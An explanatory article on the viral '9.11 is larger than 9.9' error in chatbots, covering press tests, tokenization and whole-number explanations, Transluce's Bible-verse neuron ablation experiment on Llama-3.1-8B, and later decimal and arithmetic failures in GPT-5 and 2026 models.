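# The "9.11 is larger than 9.9" error and jagged reasoning in language models

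## How the error came to light in July 2024

In July 2024, many chatbots, including several of the best at the time, said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, often with a confident explanation. The bigger number is 9.9, because it equals 9.90, and 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths. The chatbots got this primary-school question wrong even though they could solve much harder mathematics. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy soon used the mistake as an example of what he called jagged intelligence.

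A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next piece of text, called a token. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network receives it. Many tokenizers split "9.11" into "9", "." and "11", and "9.9" into "9", "." and "9". The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it.

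### From a television vote to a test for chatbots

The error was first noticed in people, after the July 13 episode of the Chinese show *Singer 2024*. The Chinese pop star Sun Nan took third place with 13.8% of the vote, just ahead of the American singer Chanté Moore with 13.11%. Some viewers thought the ranking was wrong because they took 13.11 to be the larger number. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, hashtags about the dispute drew hundreds of millions of views on the microblogging site Weibo within days. In one online poll of 5,191 people, 92% chose 13.8 as the larger number and roughly 400 people chose 13.11.

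Someone suggested asking AI which number was larger, 9.11 or 9.9. Chen reports mixed results in *Maths test stumps AI models*, published in the South China Morning Post. The Chinese chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying answered incorrectly, then corrected themselves and apologized after the user led them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen answered correctly by running a short computer program.

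The wrong answers came with workings. In Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News, 郜 (2024), in *一道小学数学题让大模型“降智”* (roughly, "A primary-school maths problem makes large models dumber"), quoted two chatbots comparing 13.8 and 13.11. Yuewen, from the company StepFun, correctly converted 0.11 to 11/100 but converted 0.8 to 8/100, and so concluded that 13.11 was larger. Kimi compared the numbers place by place but overlooked the tenths, where 8 is greater than 1, and chose 13.11 because it has a 1 in the hundredths place and 13.8 has a 0.

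The question reached an English-speaking audience through two posts on X, one by Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute for AI and one by Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI whose job was to find wordings that make models work well or badly. The longer version of Chen's report, The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models*, credits the two with making the test go viral. It says that OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from the French company Mistral AI answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. Goodside said he did not want to disparage the models. He said that "any reduction in frequency is also a delayed increase in severity", meaning that older, well-known faults had become rare enough for the remaining ones to shock people.

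Volkov's *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math* gives Goodside's exact wording as "9.11 and 9.9——which is bigger?" It is a weaker source that reads like a rough English version of a Chinese article. It also adds Google's Gemini Advanced to the list of models that failed. In the strangest working, Claude correctly split 9.11 into 9 + 1/10 + 1/100 and 9.9 into 9 + 9/10, then declared 9.11 larger than 9.90 by 0.01.

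The Chinese news outlet Yicai came closest to a survey, putting the 9.11/9.9 question to 12 leading models. Eight wrongly answered 9.11, including GPT-4o, ByteDance's Doubao and Kimi. Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's Ernie, MiniMax and Tencent's Yuanbao answered correctly. TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) gives the question in English as "9.11 and 9.9, which one is bigger?" and reports that Baidu's chatbot compared the parts after the decimal point, while Tencent's subtracted 9.9 from 9.11 and got a negative number.

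Yicai's count of eight failures among twelve models is rough. Doubao failed Yicai's test, but Chen reports that it answered correctly, using an example about having $9.90 or $9.11. Ernie passed Yicai's test, but Volkov describes it starting out right and then arguing its way to the wrong answer. Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can give both answers to one question. When Sixth Tone asked ChatGPT the 13.11/13.8 version, the replies seemed random. One read, "13.11 has a higher value when comparing the digits after the decimal point." The press tests show that the error was common in July 2024, but not that the four models that passed Yicai's test were immune to it.

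### Eleven against nine

An explanation appeared almost at once in a China Daily column of July 18, *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present* (Zhang, 2024). Zhang relayed the idea that the models find 9 equal to 9 and then compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers, ignoring the decimal point. Under this whole-number reading, 9.11 is larger because 11 is larger than 9.

Yuewen's 8/100 fits the whole-number reading well. So does a later example in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), where the small model Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and wrote, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." Indirect evidence comes from Sixth Tone, which found that ChatGPT seemed to do better comparing 13.80 with 13.11 than comparing 13.8 with 13.11. The whole-number reading predicts this difference, because 80 is larger than 11 but 8 is smaller.

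The whole-number reading doesn't fit every case, though. Kimi compared single digits and based its answer on the wrong decimal place, rather than treating 11 as eleven. Claude expanded both numbers correctly before making its mistake. A model's written working is also weak evidence of how it reached its answer, especially when it gave the answer first and only had to justify it afterward. The whole-number reading accurately describes the mistake in many cases, but it leaves open why a model that knows about decimals would make it.

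### What token splitting can explain

The usual explanation is tokenization. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) still says that 9.11 often becomes [9, ., 11] and 9.9 becomes [9, ., 9], and that the model compares the last tokens. Volkov adds that in OpenAI's tokenizer, "9" is token 24 and "11" is token 994. These numbers are only labels that the network uses to look up lists of learned values, so a higher number doesn't mean a larger quantity.

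The splitting preserves every digit and the decimal point, in order, but it can make the comparison easier to get wrong. The two digits after the point in 9.11 reach the model as a single unit, the same one that stands for eleven in "11 people", while the 9 after the point in 9.9 arrives alone. The tenths are therefore not lined up, and the model must have learned that "11" after a decimal point means one tenth and one hundredth. This is a real obstacle, but a system that does competition mathematics should be able to overcome it.

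The token account does not fit Qwen2.5-7B well. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the end of 9.11 becomes "1" and "1". Comparing the numbers token by token would have meant comparing 1 with 8, which gives the right answer. The model still wrote about eleven, so in this case the whole-number reading can't have come from a single "11" token in the question.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, examined whether a model's internal activity after reading a number represents the number's overall size or its separate digits. They studied two small models with different tokenizers. Llama 3 8B has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives "375" as one unit with no visible digits, while Mistral 7B receives one token per digit.

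Levy and Geva trained probes, which are simple formulas that read information out of a model's internal values. They placed the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, with digit *t* at the point (cos 2π*t*/10, sin 2π*t*/10), and trained one probe per digit position to turn the model's internal values into a point near the correct digit's point. The angle of the resulting point gives the digit. They trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. When they tried to read the whole value at once, they succeeded in under 1% of cases.

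Levy and Geva then checked whether Llama uses these digits. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, inside the network, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The output changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. Chance would give the exact change in 0.1% of cases. They acknowledge that the models may also hold other representations of the same number.

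If Llama can recover the 3, the 7 and the 5 from a single token for 375, it can probably recover both ones from a token for "11", which would mean that splitting 9.11 into tokens does not deprive the model of information. But a model that mainly stores digits may not readily represent 9.9 as larger than 9.11. It has to combine the digits by place, and that step can go wrong. Llama's mistakes in comparing whole numbers are consistent with this. It chose wrongly 6% of the time when two numbers differed only in the units, and 8% of the time when they differed only in the hundreds, where the gap in size is far greater.

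Levy and Geva tested no decimals, however; they expected the finding to carry over and left that to others. Error rates of a few percent also look too low to explain a mistake that eight of twelve chatbots made on one question. There is a similar mismatch in *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on 41 kinds of simple number task without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-4o added short decimals correctly about 90% of the time, yet the researchers' slides show "9.11 > 9.9" as a real GPT-4o response. A general weakness with decimals would not easily explain this pattern. Something about this pair of numbers, or the way people asked about it, seems to have made the error more likely.

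### Where 9.11 does come after 9.9

One candidate is that the same characters have other uses, in which 9.11 really does come later:

- **Software versions.** The number after the point counts releases, so version 9.11 of the name-server program BIND is newer than version 9.9. When 16x Eval, a blog about testing models, asked which *version* is bigger, it counted 9.11 as the correct answer.
- **Dates.** With the month first, 9.9 is September 9 and 9.11 is September 11, two days later.
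- **Chapter and verse.** Genesis 9:11 comes two verses after Genesis 9:9. Numbered sections in a textbook work the same way.

According to Volkov, people on X suggested within days that models might be treating "9.11" as a software version or a textbook section number. They reasoned that models had been trained on many version numbers and section headings, and could not tell from a bare "9.11" which kind of number the user meant.

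If that is right, telling the model that these are ordinary numbers should help, and it often did. TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi both switched to the correct answer for 9.11 and 9.9 when users added "in terms of numerical value". Developers told 郜 that models do better when the user calls the figures floating-point numbers, the programmer's term for numbers with a decimal point. But Goodside's attempt to specify "real numbers" still failed, according to Volkov. And in Yicai's test most models corrected themselves when a reporter merely challenged the answer, so a clarification that follows a mistake may work simply by hinting that something was wrong.

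The published workings don't support this explanation either, since they refer to fractions and hundredths but never to releases or verses. In the summer of 2024 the idea was plausible but almost untested. Direct evidence came only later, when the research organisation Transluce looked inside a model and found neurons linked to Bible verses and dates.

### Word order and answering first

According to Volkov, Goodside also found after repeated attempts that the error depended on putting the two numbers before the question. Asking "which is bigger" first and then naming the numbers produced the right answer, while changing the punctuation or phrasing made no difference as long as the numbers came first. A plausible reason is that these models process text from left to right, so what a model computes while reading "9.11" can't draw on later words. When the numbers come first, the model processes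 them before any text indicates that they are quantities to compare.

The reporters who ran the Chinese tests were probably using the harder form of the question without knowing it. Yicai's question and the headline version in Xinmin Evening News both put the numbers first, because that is the ordinary word order in Chinese. The effect of word order also counts against an explanation based on tokens alone, since changing the order leaves the digits and decimal points unchanged.

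The order of the *reply* seemed to matter as well. In August 2024, *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) pointed out that GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave their wrong verdict on 9.11 and 9.9 in the first sentence and then defended it. At that point the model has not written any reasoning to base the verdict on. Claude answered correctly without special instructions, but got the comparison wrong when Xie asked it to state the answer before explaining it. These were single exchanges, so they show that the change can happen but not how often.

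To see whether the effect was wider, Xie tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering subjects from law to common misconceptions. He asked each model every question twice, once requesting the answer first and once the reasoning first. The two answers matched on 66% to 90% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. The order often changed the answer, but putting the reasoning first did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 76.4% to 82.1% on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, but lowered it from 69.0% to 65.6% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular false beliefs.

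Xie also remarked that every wrong response he saw began with the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, however, reasoned before answering and still made the error. Comparing 9.11 and 9.8, it correctly set aside the two nines but then compared 11 with 8.

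## Transluce's experiment on Bible-verse and date neurons

A chatbot's written explanation can't settle whether the model took 9.11 for a date or a Bible verse. In *Monitor: An AI-Driven Observability Interface* (October 2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a new non-profit lab, introduced a tool for watching and changing a model's internal activity. They tried it on the question "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" The model did much better on questions of this kind after they switched off neurons associated with Bible verses. The improvement is direct evidence that those neurons contribute to the error, but much weaker evidence that the model was reading the numbers as verses.

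Transluce ran the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Anyone can download the model, so Transluce could read and change the numbers inside it, as the experiment required.

### Describing 458,752 neurons

A neuron is a single unit in the network, and its activation is a positive or negative number that the model recalculates for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Transluce needed a description of every neuron to find the ones related to the Bible. The lab's own annotator took 3.6 minutes per neuron, so describing them all would have taken one person more than 13 working years.

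In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) automated the description of neurons. They ran a large collection of web pages and chatbot conversations through Llama and saved the excerpts that produced each neuron's highest activations. They then gave samples of 10 to 20 excerpts, with the activating tokens highlighted, to a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task, and collected 25 candidate descriptions. They repeated this for the lowest activations, so each neuron has two descriptions.

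To choose among the candidate descriptions, Transluce had another model predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text, given only the text and a description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description doesn't help predict them. On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000.

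The automatic labels are therefore about as good as those written by a careful person, though neither kind predicts a neuron's behavior very well. With a scoring model that had no special training for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

### From neurons that fire to neurons that matter

Monitor uses these descriptions to show which concepts are active while the model processes a conversation. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, used the tool to study moral dilemmas and worked out from its published code what it displays. By default, Monitor can display a neuron only if its activation on some token falls within the most extreme 0.001% of that neuron's usual values, at either end. Even so, each of the study's 54 prompts, together with the model's reply, produced between 35,416 and 80,809 entries.

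The list is too long to read through, so Monitor includes an "AI linter", named after programs that flag suspicious lines of code. It groups neurons with related descriptions and points out groups that seem out of place. According to Dasdan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini first shortens each description, and another model converts the short version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard clustering method then groups descriptions with similar lists, and GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group.

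For "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?", the active groups included one for the September 11 attacks and one for gravity. Both associations are easy to understand. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, and objects near the Earth's surface accelerate downward at about 9.8 meters per second squared. But a neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer, so Meng and colleagues also calculated each neuron's attribution, an estimate of how much it pushes the model toward a particular output token:

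attribution = *a* × ∂ log *p*(*t*) / ∂*a*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *t* is the output token being studied, and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability that *t* comes next. The fraction is a gradient, which measures how fast log *p*(*t*) changes when the activation changes slightly and the other inputs to the calculation stay fixed. Multiplying the gradient by *a* estimates how far log *p*(*t*) would fall if the activation went to zero. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 has an attribution of 0.2, so switching the neuron off should make the token about 18% less likely.

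This is only an estimate, because it assumes that the effect changes linearly as the neurons' activations fall to zero. It can be badly wrong when neurons depend on one another. Ablation checks the effect directly by setting the activations to zero and running the model again.

Attribution revealed a group of neurons related to Bible verses that activation had not shown. 9.11 comes after 9.8 both as a verse and as a date, which favors the wrong answer. After Meng and colleagues switched off the "bible verses" neurons and then the "terrorist attacks" neurons, the model correctly answered that 9.8 is bigger.

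### The test on 1,280 questions

A single corrected answer could be luck, so Transluce wrote a larger set of questions comparing X.Y with X.Z, where X ran from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9 and Z from 10 to 13. They used two question templates and put the numbers in both orders, which gives 20 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 1,280 questions. Only four of these compare 9.8 with 9.11, so the test shows whether the effect extends beyond the original example.

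| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54–57% |
| 500 Bible-verse neurons | 76% |
| Bible-verse and date neurons together | 79% in the table, 77% in the text |

The Bible-verse ablation corrected a net of about 270 answers, cutting the error rate from 45% to 24%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a change that large. The 500 ablated neurons are only about one in every 900 in the model, and the random ablations show that the improvement depends on which 500 are switched off.

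However, the random neurons are a fairly weak comparison. Most neurons are probably close to zero on any particular text, so setting a random selection to zero changes little. A stronger comparison would use 500 neurons that are as active on these questions, or have equally high attributions, but are unrelated to the Bible.

The test is less informative about dates. Adding the date neurons raised the score by one to three percentage points, depending on which of the two published figures is right, and a gain of one point could easily be noise. The questions also suit verses better than dates. Every number in the set, from 1.6 to 20.13, corresponds to a real verse of Genesis, but a month-first date needs X to be 12 or less, which is true of only 768 of the 1,280 questions. If the model were reading the numbers as dates, its errors should be more common in those 768. Breaking the results down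 by X would be an easy way to check this.

Meng and colleagues left the September 11 neurons out of this test. The attacks are a plausible association for 9.11 but not for 14.12 or 3.10, and only 16 of the 1,280 questions contain 9.11. The wider test therefore provides no evidence for or against the September 11 explanation, which is supported only by the original example.

### Are the Bible-verse neurons about the Bible?

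Meng and colleagues cautioned that the neurons may add irrelevant activity that interferes with the comparison, without making the model treat the numbers as verses. Switching the neurons off would help in either case.

Another difficulty is that a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it has several roles. A neuron that fires most strongly on "John 3:16" might also respond, more weakly, to any number that follows a punctuation mark. If so, removing it would change how the model handles decimals for reasons that have little to do with the Bible.

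There are reasons to take this possibility seriously. Choi and colleagues based their descriptions mostly on the text that activates each neuron most strongly, and they warn that neurons with high attributions are sometimes active at levels outside that range. The Bible-verse group appeared when Meng and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution but not when they ranked them by activation, as one would expect if the neurons were firing at moderate levels, where their labels are least reliable. Choi and colleagues also mention "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

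Meng and colleagues also raised a concern about overfitting. Someone who keeps switching off groups of neurons until an answer changes may find a group that works for that question by chance. There are many groups to try, since the prompts that Dasdan and colleagues studied produced an average of 575 each. The 1,280 questions reduce this concern for the Bible-verse neurons, but not for the September 11 neurons.

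Neurons related to climbing also fired on the decimal question, but they made no difference to the answer. Climbing would have sounded at least as convincing an explanation as Bible verses, because in American rock-climbing grades 5.10 and 5.11 come after 5.9. If the experiment had only listed the active neurons, climbing might have become the accepted explanation.

### A score of 55% is too high

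The test's design raises a problem for the verse explanation, regardless of how the neurons are labeled. In every question, Y is a single digit and Z is at least 10. A model that always used the whole-number reading, or always read the numbers as verses, would choose X.Z every time and score 0%, but Llama scored 55% with its neurons unaltered.

Llama might have used the whole-number reading on some questions and compared the decimals properly on others, or it might have been close to guessing. General distraction would produce a score near 50% if it left the model unable to compare the numbers.

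A model that favors the number in one position would also score near 50% on Transluce's questions, because the correct number comes first in half of them and second in the other half. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) describes this behavior in two other small models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. When comparing numbers written in different notations, they almost always named the second number, regardless of the values.

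Using both orders stops a position preference from producing a high score, but averaging over them can hide such a preference. A model that got 100% with the correct number first and 10% with it second would average 55%. If Llama behaved like that, the ablation may have weakened its position preference rather than removed a biblical reading. Separate scores for the two orders would show whether this happened.

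### The shorter number is always right

The more serious problem is that the correct answer, X.Y, is always the shorter number. A model that always chose the number with fewer digits would score 100%, so an ablation could raise the model's score by making it favor shorter numbers, even if it became no better at comparing decimals.

Bible-verse neurons could plausibly have this effect. Verse numbers often have two digits, so neurons that help the model write "John 3:16" may make two-digit tokens more likely after a punctuation mark. Llama's tokenizer treats "11" as one token, so after "9.", the reply has to continue with either "8" or "11". If switching off the neurons made "11" less likely there, the model would write 9.8 more often. Switching off random neurons doesn't test this explanation, because there is no reason to expect them to favor numbers of a particular length.

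A better test would include pairs in which the longer number is larger:

| Pair | Larger number | Whole-number reading | Always choosing the shorter number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | wrong | right |
| 9.2 and 9.85 | 9.85 | right | wrong |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | 9.80 | right | no preference |

If the ablation stops the model from reading the numbers as Bible verses and leaves it able to compare decimals, accuracy should rise on pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 and stay high on pairs like 9.2 and 9.85. If it only makes the model favor shorter numbers, accuracy should rise on the first kind of pair and fall on the second. Pairs of equal length, such as 9.80 and 9.11, would help show whether the ablation damaged or improved comparison in general.

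Pairs like 9.2 and 9.85 are essential for detecting a preference for short numbers. When two numbers are the same before the point, a longer decimal part that is smaller as a whole number is also smaller as a decimal, because its digits stand for smaller fractions. The whole-number reading is therefore wrong only when the shorter number is larger, and always picking the shorter number gives the right answer to those questions. The preference can produce errors only on questions where the whole-number reading is right.

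The test should also include questions for which verse order gives the correct answer, such as whether verse 9:8 or verse 9:11 comes later. If the Bible-verse neurons encode the order of verses, the model should do worse on these questions without them. If it did just as well, that would count against the biblical explanation.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler comparison more thoroughly in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit whole numbers, using 1,000 pairs in both orders. They copied internal activity from one question into another and checked how the answer changed. When they copied activity from a question about 60 and 10 into a question about 3 and 10, the model answered 3 rather than 60, so the copied activity must have carried the *position* of the larger number, not its value. They traced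 the comparison to 12 neurons, and holding those neurons fixed substantially weakened the effect of copying.

Hindupur and colleagues did not test decimals, but their method would suit the Bible-verse neurons well. Researchers could copy the activity of those neurons from a question that Llama gets wrong into one that it gets right. If the neurons make the model read decimals as verses, the copied activity should cause new mistakes. This would test whether the neurons can produce the error, whereas ablation shows only that the model does better without them.

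### Attempts to repeat the finding

There has been little follow-up work. A reader who commented on Transluce's launch letter described a similar repair after Llama answered that there are no r's in "berry". The reader found active neuron groups for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. Llama then correctly counted two r's. The anecdote is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the original 9.8 and 9.11 example, because the reader picked the neurons after seeing the error and checked only one answer.

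The closest thing to a replication is in an appendix to *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), which studies the same model. Sandoval used Monitor's code to look for neurons behind the same error, but adjusting eight of them did not correct it. This is little evidence for or against the Bible-verse result, because Sandoval chose the eight by how their activity differed between two prompt formats, and most of them had almost the same activation in both.

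## What changed the answer in later tests and later models

Sandoval's August 2025 paper is mainly about prompt format, the text wrapped around a question, and the search for faulty neurons was a side experiment. Sandoval asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. With "Answer:" after the question, the model always chose 9.8. With "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it, the model always got it wrong. With the official chat format, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, it made the error 95% of the time.

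The format seems to affect the answer through attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one token to another. When Sandoval copied the attention output at layer 10 from a run in the working format into a run in the failing one, the model chose 9.8. Copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying at layer 9 or layer 11 did not correct the answer.

Sandoval's evidence is weaker than it first appears. Sandoval reports 1,000 runs per format, but at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, so they are largely one run repeated. It is hard to see how near-identical runs could fail 95% of the time. Of five number pairs, only 9.8/9.11 and 10.9/10.11 produced the error, and the repair worked only on 9.8/9.11. The appendix also contradicts the main text by listing the "Q:" and "A:" format as the one that reliably succeeds.

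The three pairs answered correctly were 8.7/8.12, 7.85/7.9 and 3.4/3.25. The whole-number reading gives the wrong answer on all three, so a model that always used it would have failed all five pairs. Both failing pairs contain .11, but five pairs are far too few to draw a conclusion from that.

### When the right comparison stays inside the model

Changing the notation can also lead to mistakes. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The first number is 570, so the answer is 580. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 55.1% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

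Yuchi and colleagues then checked whether a linear classifier could find the right answer in the model's internal state after the model had processed the question. The classifier multiplies each internal value by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the first number if the total is above zero. They trained it on 8,000 questions and tested it on 1,600 others.

| Model | Stated answers | Classifier reading the internal state | Stated answers after extra training |
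|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% |

Saying that the models "know" the answer is a little generous. The classifier learned from 8,000 labeled examples, while the model had a single worked example in its prompt. A classifier can also pick out information that the model never uses, and Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate how the models use it. The last column strengthens their case because, after a short round of extra training on the same kind of question, Llama's stated answers became about as accurate as the classifier. The original model probably already had the information needed for a correct answer but mostly failed to turn it into one.

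According to a footnote in the paper, the models compared numbers in the *same* notation with 100% accuracy. The choice of numbers probably explains why the 9.11 error didn't appear. For the results in the table, the researchers started with two whole numbers, such as 570 and 580, which have no decimal part to misread, and then rewrote one of them in scientific notation.

Yuchi and colleagues also built a set with random decimals, such as 570.23 and 871.6, but two such numbers would rarely have the same whole-number part. Random two-digit whole-number parts match in about one in 90 pairs, and longer ones match less often. A model could therefore do almost perfectly on such pairs and still fail on 9.9 and 9.11.

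### GPT-5 and the missing 1

A year after the viral posts, similar numbers caught out a new flagship model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and the next day VentureBeat reported that it had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11. Subtracting 5.11 from both sides gives the solution:

x = 5.90 − 5.11 = 0.79

A common wrong answer was −0.21. The United Nations University article *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* reports that both GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o gave it for a similar equation, 10.9 = x + 10.11, whose solution is also 0.79.

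The wrong answer, −0.21, is too low by exactly 1, and a forgotten borrow in column subtraction would produce it. If a model treats 5.11 as the larger number, x should be negative, so the model might compute 5.11 − 5.90 and put a minus sign in front. The hundredths column gives 1 − 0 = 1. The tenths column needs a 1 borrowed from the units, which gives 11 − 9 = 2. If the model then doesn't subtract the borrowed 1 from the units, it gets 0.21, and the minus sign makes that −0.21.

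This is only a reconstruction, since nobody has traced the calculation inside GPT-5. But it fits the digits better than the idea that the model treated the decimal parts as whole numbers throughout, which would give 9 − 11 = −2 and an answer such as −0.2 or −0.02. The model seems to have lined up the decimal places correctly but got the order of the two numbers wrong.

The best available counts come from a user's informal test in *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user asked four versions of GPT-5 to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, 50 times each. The non-reasoning chat version solved it 4 times. The main reasoning model, set to minimal reasoning, solved it 47 times. Two smaller reasoning models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, each solved it all 50 times at the same setting.

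The gap between 4 and 47 is too large to be luck, and model size doesn't explain it either, since the smallest model got a perfect score. Written reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the test doesn't isolate its effect, because the chat version and the reasoning models also differ in training, and "minimal" leaves little room for it. Training a model to reason may also improve its quick answers.

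Small changes to the prompt also affected accuracy. The same user found that the chat version was right about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line and about 10% when the same words ran over three lines. Another user reported that the model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. With the extra zero, comparing the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the right order, as it does with 13.80 and 13.11. The effect of the line breaks is harder to explain because they, like Sandoval's formats, leave the numbers unchanged.

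This helps explain why people using "GPT-5" could get different answers. ChatGPT used a router to decide whether the model should reason before replying, and VentureBeat relayed complaints that the router seemed to skip the reasoning for many users. UNU also got different answers from GPT-5 in Microsoft 365. In "Work" mode it answered −0.21, but in "Web" mode it wrote and ran a short program and got 0.79. UNU attributes the difference to the two modes sending the question to different models, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

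UNU also describes a conversation in which GPT-5 first answered 0.79. The writer switched to GPT-4o, which answered −0.21, then switched back to GPT-5, which now also answered −0.21. By then the wrong answer was part of GPT-5's input and could easily have influenced it, but this was a single conversation, so the change could also have been chance.

### When written reasoning is not enough

Written reasoning lets a model rewrite 9.8 as 9.80 before comparing it with 9.11, but the model may not do so. In the transcript from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before answering but compared 11 with 8 along the way. The rest of its reasoning followed logically from that mistake, so more steps of the same kind would not have corrected it.

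Another copy of the model in the transcript was trained to use a search engine and run Python code. Given the same question, it wrote a one-line program to check whether 9.8 > 9.11, got "True", and answered 9.8. On a set of heavy calculations, the standard model scored 36.9% without tools and 64.2% with them, while the copy trained in when to use them scored 98.6%.

A model that can use code doesn't have to compare the numbers itself, but it still has to run the program and report the result. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro run code to add whole numbers. It did far better than models without code, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

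More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni tested Gemini 3 on basic number tasks at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. On numbers within the usual length range, accuracy fell from 92.5% at the lowest setting to 86.4% at the highest, while average tokens per question rose from 293 to 6,247. On longer numbers, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%.

Ni also found that, on the longer numbers, extra reasoning added about 29 percentage points on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic, but only about 9 points on a group of tasks that includes comparing numbers and converting between formats. Ni interprets this to mean that reasoning lets a model keep track of carries and columns but can't change how the tokenizer splits the question. The point about the tokenizer is less convincing, because a model can rewrite a number digit by digit before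 comparing it.

### What researchers measured in 2026

Ni's August 2026 survey still gives "9.11 > 9.9" as an example of what the best models get wrong, but reports no test of that pair. The tests it reports cover GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3, and include comparisons of decimals of increasing length. Claude maintained at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than the other two. Ni attributes the difference to tokenizers, though the three models differ in many other ways.

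Some of the survey's figures may be unreliable. The survey reports that Gemini 3, at its lowest reasoning setting, scored 26.4% on a set of grade-school word problems, which is so low that the prompts or the grading may have been faulty. The reference list still contains a reminder to check one of its entries before submission.

In a narrower and more careful test, Bie and colleagues had several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, each add 10,000 pairs of whole numbers, 100 at each length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

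Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 87.9% of Claude's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 should be 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. In a "close carry" error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. For example, missing the carry in 11 + 19 gives an answer that starts with 2 instead of 3.

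Errors on close carries look largely random. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, its chance of getting all *n* of them right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 20 such columns, that chance is about 82%, so even a very small error rate per column becomes noticeable in long sums.

None of these sums contained a decimal, but both kinds of error resemble the decimal mistakes. Comparing 9.9 with 9.11 requires lining up the 9 with the first 1 after the point, and a lost borrow would produce −0.21. Bie and colleagues link many of the misalignments to tokenization, particularly in models whose tokens hold several digits. The token explanation therefore has better support than it had in 2024, though for long whole numbers rather than for 9.11.

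The closest available test of the newest models is *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on November 24. The exam has 544 easy prompts in families of four related questions. A model earns full credit for a family only if it answers the variants correctly on repeated attempts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

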